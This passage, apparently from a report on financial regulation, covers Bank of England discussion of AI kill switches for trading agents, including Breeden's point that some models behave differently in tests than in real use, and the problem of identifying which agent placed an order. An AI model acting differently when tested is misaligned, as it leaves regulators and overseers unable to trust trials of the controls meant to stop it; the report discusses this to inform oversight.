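Breeden suggested testing these remedies in the Bank's simulated markets. She also noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which would make a successful trial of a kill switch less convincing. Goldstein's argument that trading programs can't tell a laboratory from a market holds for simple Q-learning programs but probably not for agents built on language models.

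The idea gained support over the following months. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called on 30 September for an AI kill switch before regulation is in place. In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee asked for safeguards to grow with agents' authority, but Business Quarter's account mentions neither a trigger level for a switch nor who would operate it.

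The committee also raised a more basic problem when discussing agents that act for consumers. Financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. A switch that stops only AI agents would depend on the same information, because an exchange can't block an agent's orders if it can't tell them from anyone else's.
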